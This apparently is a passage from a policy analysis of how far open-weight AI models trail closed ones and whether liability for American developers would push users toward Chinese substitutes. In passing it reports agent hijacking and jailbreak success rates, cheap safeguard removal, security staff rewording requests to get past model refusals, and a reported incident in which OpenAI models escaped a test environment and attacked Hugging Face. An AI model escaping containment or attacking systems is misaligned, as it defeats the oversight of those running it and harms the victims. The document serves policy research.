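*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open model with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

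A lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Lags at release have gone up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. Closed models also improve in jumps, so a difference of a few points in score can add weeks to the lag. The 14 points between Kimi and Ergo amount to 84 days. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

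Other overall estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. After Kimi K3 came out in July, the Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found a similar discrepancy. Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026),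 the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written.

The most detailed study of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

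AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. A model may also stall halfway because it cannot plan over many steps, not because it lacks hacking skill. The simulated networks had no active defenders. But AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

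An open model came close to matching that jump within about four months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it against Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, and fully took over other programs in 4 per cent of tasks, compared with 6 per cent. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

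Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous. But Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models at hacking. In mid-October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that lag is measured from mid-October, it was closer to four or five months when GLM-5.3 was released in August, which fits Anthropic's results.

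| Source | Date | Open model and ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Ergo, overall | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
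| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

### American open models against Chinese ones

If liability had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on 1 December, anyone who wanted an open model could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a foreign model that had a higher overall score and had been available for 27 days. Ergo's 177-day lag behind Claude is irrelevant here, because people who needed model weights could not have obtained Claude's.

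The lag behind closed models matters if an American company is considering publishing one of the best models in existence. No open model yet matches the 368 points of Claude Fable 5.2. If Moonshot's next models trail the best closed ones by 64 to 95 days, as its last two did, a Chinese open model would catch up about two to three months after Fable 5.2 first came out. Withholding an American model's weights could therefore keep its abilities out of open models for roughly two to three months at most. For the open models that American companies published in late 2026, that delay would have been much shorter or zero.

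The same is probably true of hacking. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If that is right, every American open model at the time was a weaker hacking tool than one people could already download from China. Ergo came out after that judgment and after all the hacking assessments in the table.

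### Why an overall score can mislead

Kimi K3 shows how far a model's hacking ability can lag behind its overall ability. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 reports that on its release in July, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one overall index, behind two closed American models. The British and American institutes then tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, as described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

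Kimi K3 did better in the 32-step network attack, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes called these results preliminary and based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on the Chrome test alone. The security firm Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

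The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would get many examples of ordinary programming and few of attacks. This is speculation, but if it is right, a Chinese model could match an American one on most tests and attackers would still find it a poor substitute.

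DeepSeek's results are just as uneven. In CAISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 90 per cent of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, close to the 96 per cent scored by GPT-5.5, a closed American model. It scored 44 per cent on rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent, while CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score at 32 per cent from only some of the challenges.

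An overall score can also make a substitute look less dangerous than it is. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general but only four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI's figures instead show a longer lag in hacking than overall, although they cover different months and models. An analyst therefore can't estimate the lag in a dangerous capability by adjusting the overall lag by a fixed number of months.

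Even "hacking" may be too broad a category for judging substitutes. Commey notes that one model can replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Much less evidence exists for biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. CAISI's biology test recorded whether models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

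### Downloading a model and running it

The strongest open models are too large for almost anyone to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes of memory, which would fill 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and running it requires more. It uses only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, for each piece of text, according to the blog post *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and a Week That Reset the Open-Weight Frontier*. This greatly reduces the computation, but all the experts still have to be in memory.

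If each processor rents for $3 an hour, the 64 that Moonshot recommends would cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. That would be too expensive for a teenager with a laptop, but a successful ransomware gang could afford it.

Most users don't need their own processors, because they can pay a company that runs the model for many customers. Moonshot stopped accepting subscriptions three days after Kimi K3's launch because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the model too.

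AISI estimated the cost of its tests at the developers' advertised prices. One attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both models in the pair always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek's low price partly reflects lower ability, since it got less far through the network attack than a closed model from seven months earlier that was not among the best even then. But when attempts are cheap, an attacker can make up for some unreliability by trying again. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten tries, and even at $85 a try, ten tries would cost only $850.

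Real attacks can also be cheap. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 these fixes. With about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds that this worked for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

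An attacker who rents access this way gives up some secrecy, because the company that runs the model could log requests and close accounts. Attackers who want to avoid this monitoring need their own hardware or a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best closed models within a year. For someone with only a laptop, the lag may therefore be up to a year, several months longer than the figures in the table.

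Hardware limits could also matter for Ergo, which has about 1.1 trillion parameters and needs a little over a third of the memory that Kimi K3.1 Pro does. An attacker who could run Ergo but not Kimi would need a Chinese model of about Ergo's size as a substitute. Alibaba's Qwen family already offers many alternatives to small American models, but it is unclear how well they compare at specific harmful tasks.

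### What the safety comparisons compare

The relative hazard, k, depends on both how capable a substitute is and how readily it helps with harm. CAISI published its first comparison of DeepSeek with American models in September 2025. It included a test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

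Some Chinese models have improved since then. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, though attacks CAISI tailored to each model succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. This finding and CAISI's result on the 30 requests can both be right, because those requests stated a malicious purpose and many technical tasks do not.

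The newer Chinese models' safeguards were no better. Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the two institutes asked for. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude.

Most of these results compare a downloaded Chinese model with an American service, so they are weaker evidence that k is far above 1 than they seem. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the model had only the safeguards built into its weights. The American models had built-in safeguards plus the developer's filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A downloaded American model would also lack those filters unless the user added them.

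A useful estimate of k requires testing an American open model, such as Ergo, on the same harmful tasks as the Chinese model its users would choose instead. The American models named in the 2026 safety assessments are all closed. CAISI's 2025 study did include OpenAI's open gpt-oss, but its headline figures do not give gpt-oss's results separately. Raschka's 2026 comparison includes an American open model, but it measures only capability. So although the Chinese models' low refusal rates are good evidence that the substitutes are dangerous, they are weak evidence that the substitutes are more dangerous than the American open models they would replace.

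### Relative hazard for different users

Someone determined to misuse a model can remove the safeguards from either American or Chinese ones. Vonk estimates that doing this to GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, little more than the computing cost of one of the Firefox attacks. For this user, k depends almost entirely on which model is better at the task. The best Chinese open models are at least as capable overall as the best American ones, so k is probably close to 1, and lower for tasks at which the Chinese models are unusually weak.

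However, if American developers filtered dangerous material out of their training data and Chinese developers did not, k could be well above 1 even for experts.

Casual misusers are more likely to give up when a model refuses. Suppose an American open model answers 20 per cent of their harmful requests and an equally capable Chinese one answers 60 per cent. Then k is 3 for these users. The figure falls towards 1 if they can easily find a copy of the American model with its safeguards already removed, as they often can.

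Ordinary users can also cause harm unintentionally if someone hijacks their AI agent. These users have no reason to remove safeguards, so a model's built-in resistance to hijacking still helps after release. For them, k could be above 1 with older DeepSeek models and close to 1 with GLM-5.2, depending on how well the American open model resists the same attacks.

If the same fraction of each group switches, the overall k is the average of the groups' values, weighted by each group's share of the harm that the American model causes. Suppose determined misusers cause 70 per cent of that harm with a k of 1, casual misusers 20 per cent with a k of 3, and hijacked agents 10 per cent with a k of 2. The average is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.5, so liability reduces global harm as long as leakage is below 67 per cent. If the substitute were only half as dangerous as the American model in the hands of determined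 misusers, the average would fall to 1.15, and liability would reduce harm as long as leakage was below 87 per cent. These shares are guesses, but the example shows that the result depends heavily on how well the substitute serves the most capable attackers, which is what current tests measure best.

The table lists the evidence for each input to the net-risk formula, with k divided into its parts.

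| Input | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in use of reachable developers' open models (X) | Unknown | The veto of SB 1047 left no before-and-after data |
| Leakage rate (L) | Inferred, probably high for ordinary use | Switching is easy, and Chinese models already lead in use |
| Substitutes' overall capability (part of k) | Measured | Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Ergo |
| Substitutes' hacking ability (part of k) | Partly measured | Most tests compare Chinese open models with American closed ones |
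| Substitutes' biological capability (part of k) | Mostly unknown | Few published tests, some of which do not check accuracy |
| k for determined misusers | Inferred, about 1 | They can remove safeguards cheaply from either model |
| k for casual misusers | Inferred, probably above 1 | Chinese models often comply, but comparable tests of American open models are lacking |
| k for hijacked agents | Unknown | Results vary widely between Chinese models |
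| Extra care in remaining releases (c) | Unknown | Data filtering works in experiments, but its use under a liability rule is untested |
| Protection lost when use stops (p) | Unknown | Single incidents such as the one at Hugging Face |
| Harm per unit of domestic use (h) | Unknown | Affects the direction of the result only when c or p matters |

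## What a delay is worth when a substitute is on its way

If an American developer withholds a model that is better than every open rival, other people can't run one that capable on their own computers until a substitute arrives. The value of that delay depends on how long it lasts, who has to wait and what they would have done with the model.

### Fixed and random delays

Suppose a published model would cause the same amount of harm every year for ever. If its developer withholds it and an equally harmful substitute appears t years later, the world avoids t years of harm. Analysts usually give later harm less weight. At a discount rate of r, harm that starts t years late has a total weight of only e^(−rt) times what it would have had, so

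Share of harm averted = 1 − e^(−rt)

At Commey's illustrative discount rate of 0.35 a year, a three-month delay averts about 8 per cent of the harm and a one-year delay averts 30 per cent.

A discount rate of 0.35 a year is much higher than governments normally use for public projects. At 0.05 a year, a three-month delay would avert only about 1 per cent of the harm. A high rate is easier to justify if the harm fades over time, for instance because people gradually fix the software flaws that the model can exploit. Harm that fades at 0.30 a year, discounted at 0.05, gives the same result as permanent harm discounted at 0.35.

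Nobody knows in advance when a substitute will arrive. Commey assumes that it is equally likely to arrive in any given week, however long people have already waited. If it arrives at a rate of s per year, the average wait is 1/s years. Averaging e^(−rt) over all the possible waits gives s/(r + s), which is the share of harm that still happens, so

Share of harm averted = r / (r + s)

Commey's baseline substitution rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, so withholding averts 0.35/1.30, or about 27 per cent, of the harm they would do. Defenders also need substitutes, and at their baseline rate of 0.70 they lose 0.35/1.05, or about 33 per cent, of the access an immediate release would have given them.

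| Average wait | Arrival rate (s) | Averted by a fixed delay | Averted by a random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 8% | 8% |
| 6 months | 2 | 16% | 15% |
| 12.6 months | 0.95 | 31% | 27% |
| 17 months | 0.70 | 39% | 33% |

A delay of random length averts less harm on average than a fixed delay with the same mean, because a substitute that arrives early adds more discounted harm than one that arrives equally late prevents.

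Commey's rates imply longer waits than the measured gap between open and closed models. AISI found that gap to be four to seven months in hacking ability. If that were also the average wait, withholding would avert 10 to 17 per cent of the harm. But Commey cautions that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time a particular attacker needs. An attacker might steal the weights before any rival publishes a match, or spend months getting the rival model to work.

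If an attacker could get a substitute by several independent routes, the substitute's arrival rate is the sum of the rates for each route. For example, foreign releases might contribute 0.50 a year, distillation of a hosted model 0.30 and theft 0.15, for a total of 0.95. If the developer's security made theft impossible, the rate would fall to 0.80 and the share averted would rise only from 27 to 30 per cent, because the two larger routes would stay open.

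### Commey's groups and policies

In Commey's July 2026 model, a developer already has an AI system useful for both attack and defence. The model divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes when the developer restricts access. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources, and their number grows as public access gets cheaper. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of whom lack the money or contacts to get access another way.

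The developer chooses between four policies:

- controlled access, through its own servers or to approved users;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does;
- open weights with default safeguards;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

The default safeguards in the third policy deter only opportunists, and they hinder defenders by 13 per cent in the baseline.

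Immediate release gives sophisticated adversaries and defenders access on the same day. Under restriction, adversaries have access for longer on average if and only if they find substitutes at a higher rate than defenders do, as in Commey's baseline. In any single case, defenders may still find a substitute first.

Which group gains more from release depends on both how much release improves each group's access and how much each group can do with the model. In Commey's example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, release has still added slightly more to adversaries' expected capability (0.68) than to defenders' (0.61). Release can favour adversaries much more strongly if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, it adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries'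 expected capability as to defenders'.

### The threshold for broad release

In a simplified version of the model, Commey asks how fast adversaries must find substitutes before broad release becomes better than controlled access. Suppose that keeping the capability from sophisticated adversaries for ever would be worth 100 units. Controlled access achieves only a share of this, r/(r + s), because they eventually find a substitute. Let N be everything else that release adds, which includes better defence and wider benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. Broad release is then better when

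N > 100 × r / (r + s)

At Commey's baseline rates, the right-hand side is 27. If N is 40, broad release is better when s is above 0.525, which means an average wait of less than about 23 months. If N is 20, s must be above 1.4, which means an average wait of less than about nine months.

The threshold may not exist. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are bad enough to make N negative, controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. If N is above 100, broad release is better even if they never find one. The argument that "the adversaries will get it anyway" is therefore not enough to settle the question, because it concerns only s and the answer also depends on N.

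### What 2,048 combinations of assumptions produce

In Commey's full model, a large gap between attackers and defenders can do disproportionately more harm than a small one. The best length for the defender-first window at the baseline is 1.72 years, which scores −1.067, ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112, controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. Commey cautions against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the model capped the window at two years and the best length was close to that cap.

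Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of values spread across the ranges of 13 inputs, such as the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the strength of the safeguards, and repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | Best at this share of points, reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
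| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access comes out ahead about four times as often with the wide ranges as with the narrow ones, so the result depends heavily on how sure the analyst is about the inputs.

Safeguarded release came out best at 43.6 per cent of the points Commey chose to test. Like the other shares, this would be the chance that the option is best only if every point were equally likely to describe the real world, and Commey estimated none of the ranges from data. At 6.9 per cent of the points, the best option's lead was too small to mean much.

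Controlled access's share of wins falls from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution to 12.9 per cent in the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest. The leakage argument is mostly about adversary substitution, but opportunistic misuse has a larger effect in this model.

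The model assumes that, apart from misuse and security, open weights always bring more benefits than controlled access, for example through privacy and competition. Commey considers this the most consequential assumption in the model's structure. The exercise varies the size of the advantage of open weights but never reverses it. Controlled access wins at 31.5 per cent of points when the advantage is small and at 6.5 per cent when it is large.

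### Why opportunists can reverse the result

A state agency that cannot download an AI model may steal it, but a fraudster with no technical skill probably won't. In Commey's model, release therefore adds much more to what opportunists can do than to what sophisticated adversaries can do. At the baseline rates, release raises the chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points for a sophisticated adversary, 50 points for a defender, and 100 points for an opportunist with no other route to it.

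The baseline result for safeguarded release assumes that safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. If that figure fell below about 42 per cent and Commey's other baseline numbers stayed the same, controlled access would score higher than immediate safeguarded release, though a defender-first window would still beat both. If safeguards deterred nobody, safeguarded release would score about −2.2, well below controlled access.

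A drop of that size is plausible because safeguards deter fewer opportunists once altered copies are easy to find. Commey's model keeps the figure constant over time, which probably makes safeguarded release look better than it is.

### Whether defenders can use a head start

A delay can also reduce harm after it ends if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose a three-month delay gives them time to cut later harm by a fifth. The delay alone averts 8 per cent of the harm, and cutting the other 92 per cent by a fifth raises the total averted to about 27 per cent.

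*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for this kind of delay. In its model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Attackers therefore tend to finish first when both sides have the same AI model. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defenders' overall position barely changed. Attack frequency was 0.26 when only the defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers used its predecessor.

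Landolt and colleagues found that early access for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of simulations, depending on which model the developer was releasing. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the best early-access window was about 168 days. But they assumed that attackers cannot get a comparable AI model until the window closes. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated adversary would have a 35 per cent chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. If the average wait for a substitute were six months, the chance would be 60 per cent. GPT-5.1 estimated how well each AI model attacks and defends by playing five different security experts, so Landolt's percentages, like Commey's, are not based on measurements.

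Commey's formula for a head start compares how fast defenders deploy protection with how fast adversaries find substitutes. At rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, defenders finish first 72 per cent of the time (2.5/3.45), provided the window is long enough. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, that falls to 11 per cent, and a longer window doesn't help.

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is an example of such a window. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and they had fixed 75, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Many of the reports were recent, and serious flaws took about two weeks on average to fix, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Large companies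 seem to have coped better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes. The security firm VulnCheck found after five months that Anthropic had published only a small fraction of its findings and that the published figures did not agree with one another. The head start produced some fixes, but nobody has shown how many attacks it prevented.

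Landolt and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the premise, used to argue for open release, that giving everyone a better model helps defenders. Joshua Saxe defends this premise in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), arguing that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe also argues that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI and have less to gain from it. Commey's results depend heavily on who is right. As the value of having many independent defenders rises from the bottom of its range to the top, the share of points at which safeguarded open weights win rises from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent.

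### Hugging Face's use of an open model

Hugging Face used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 intrusion after hosted models refused, which is an example of an open model's defensive value. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the intruders were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test environment and attacked from 9 to 13 July.

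Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 helped staff reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours, when such work usually takes days. Running the model on the company's own computers also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a tested open model ready before an attack, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

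Other defenders have had similar trouble. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes an exercise at the security company ExtraHop in which many models refused to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw. Most cooperated when staff left out the flaw's name and described only the suspicious network traffic, but one major model refused every version of the request. Security companies are now building products that switch to another model, sometimes an open one, after a refusal.

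Developers can reduce this problem without publishing weights. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders. The first removes the separate filters from GPT-5.6 Sol and covers incident response. The second offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95 per cent of a set of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its filters and 2 per cent without them, so nearly all of its refusals on these requests came from its training. The requests involved tasks such as bypassing logins, so the low figures are weak evidence of how well the unfiltered model would handle an attack log.

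Approved access still has drawbacks for a defender in Hugging Face's position. The company would have needed approval before the attack, and it would have sent its stolen credentials to an outside firm. Small organisations also need help to use such tools, as OpenAI notes in announcing a pilot that combines access with training for local governments and water systems.

The case is good evidence that defenders in an emergency sometimes need an open model so urgently that even a week's wait would make it useless. It is weaker evidence against liability for American developers, because a Chinese model that could do the work was already public.

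### From restriction to liability

Commey compares policies as if a planner could choose one. A liability rule leaves the choice to each developer and changes what that developer has to pay. Commey's model can represent this because its private developer weighs profit against the share of the harm it has to pay for. Liability raises that share for an American company that courts can reach, but hardly changes it for a foreign laboratory with no American assets.

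A liable developer pays for harm its model causes but gets no credit for harm its model prevents. Suppose an open release would cause $60 million of harm through misuse and prevent $55 million through defensive use, while a hosted version would cause $20 million and prevent $10 million. Net harm is $5 million with open release and $10 million with hosting, so open release is safer. But if the developer earns $20 million from open release and $12 million from hosting, it will switch to hosting once it has to pay for more than a fifth of the harm its model causes. Commey notes that even without liability, a developer can restrict its model too much, because it profits from hosted access and ignores the protection that others lose.

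Liability would also allow substitutes that a planner's restriction would not, because careful American developers would keep publishing under a fault standard. If foreign substitutes arrive at a rate of 2 a year and other American releases add 1 more, the share of harm averted falls from 15 to 10 per cent. If the rule leads developers to withhold only half of the models in question, the average share averted falls further, to 5 per cent.

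In Commey's model, each group finds substitutes independently, but the most likely substitute for an American open model is a Chinese one that everyone can download on the same day. The biggest change is that, if this were the only route, all three groups would lose the same share of their access and restriction would favour none of them. The delay would then avert 15 per cent of the American model's net harm or, if that model prevented more harm than it caused, remove 15 per cent of its net protection. Sophisticated adversaries with other routes would still have a small advantage: if theft and similar methods added 0.5 a year to the rate at which they find substitutes, they would lose 12 per cent of their access, while the other groups would lose 15 per cent.

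A public foreign release would also give opportunists access. In Commey's model, controlled access does well when opportunistic misuse is severe, because it keeps most opportunists out while the restriction lasts. Most of that advantage disappears if they can download a comparable Chinese model after six months on average. More of it would remain if the Chinese model were too large for them to run and they had to wait for a smaller one.

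Commey's central point, that the value of withholding depends on whom it delays, applies to liability as much as to any other restriction. So does the warning that rapid substitution alone does not justify release. The ranking of the four policies is harder to apply to liability, because a court cannot order a defender-first window in advance. A fault standard could still encourage one if courts treated early access for defenders as evidence of care. Under strict liability, the developer would benefit from the window only to the extent that it prevented damage.

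## Ways to reduce leakage

A legislature that wants developers to pay for harm can combine liability with measures that discourage people from switching to foreign and anonymous models, or that make those models safer. Most of these measures are meant to lower the leakage rate (L). Some lower the relative hazard of the substitutes (k), while support for domestic releases reduces the fall in domestic use (X), leaving less for foreign models to replace. Many of the measures also prevent some protective use.

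In an earlier example, liability removed 40 units of domestic use, but 32 of them moved to models outside the rule's reach that were 1.5 times as dangerous, so harm rose by 8 (32 × 1.5 − 40). The same example helps show how much each measure could change the result.

### Europe's carbon levy on imports

Since January 2026, companies that import cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity into the European Union have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide emitted in producing them. The charge is roughly the price of a European emissions permit, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. If making a tonne of foreign steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a European permit costs €80, and the producer's own government charges €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes 2 × (€80 − €10) = €140. With the €20 the producer paid at home, the total is €160,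 which is what a European steelmaker with equal emissions would pay if it had to buy all its permits. The charge will reach this full level only in 2034, because European producers still get some permits free.

The levy lowers L by removing the cost advantage of foreign steel in Europe. In the simulations that Branger and Quirion collected, leakage averaged 6 per cent with a border adjustment and 14 per cent without one. Some leakage remains because the levy does little about cheaper fuel abroad and does not help European steelmakers compete in other countries. A foreign producer can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which makes Europe's imports cleaner without reducing emissions.

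A carbon border adjustment requires a port where someone declares the goods and a way to estimate the carbon in them. Model weights don't pass through customs and usually have no price, and nobody can calculate in advance how much harm they will do. Liability doesn't require an advance estimate, because a court assesses the damage after it happens, but it still requires someone inside the border who can pay.

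### Who is the importer of a download?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). A model published in November, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, is therefore too early for it, but the next version would not be.

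If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, who is someone in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. If neither exists in the EU, the victim can claim against a fulfilment service, which does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. That definition fits a parcel warehouse much better than a website that hosts files.

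An importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the European market. "Placing" means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Someone who downloads a model for personal use doesn't supply it to anyone, so they are not an importer in this sense. The table applies these definitions to a foreign open-weight model, which no court has yet done.

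| How the model reaches people in the EU | Who in the EU could be liable |
|---|---|
| A company builds it into a product that it sells | That company, as the product's manufacturer |
| A company alters it substantially and supplies the new version commercially | That company, as the new version's manufacturer |
| A company sells hosted access and is the first to supply the model commercially in the EU | That company, probably as importer |
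| A company sells hosted access after the foreign laboratory has put the model on the EU market itself | The laboratory's representative, if it has one; the company only as a distributor |
| A person or company downloads it for private or internal use | The laboratory's representative, if it has one and the release was commercial |

A distributor is liable only if no manufacturer, importer or other responsible business in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. A company that hosts a Chinese model might be able to avoid liability by naming the site it got the weights from. Online platforms have even more protection. They are liable like distributors only if they let consumers buy from traders and present the product so that an average consumer would think the platform supplied it. Hugging Face shows who uploaded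 each model, so it would probably fall outside this rule.

The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open ones, to appoint a representative in the EU before entering the European market. This could help victims, because a Chinese laboratory that obeyed the Act would give them somebody in Europe to sue. But the representative might have few assets, and a laboratory that ignored the Act would not appoint one.

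### The exemption for open-source software

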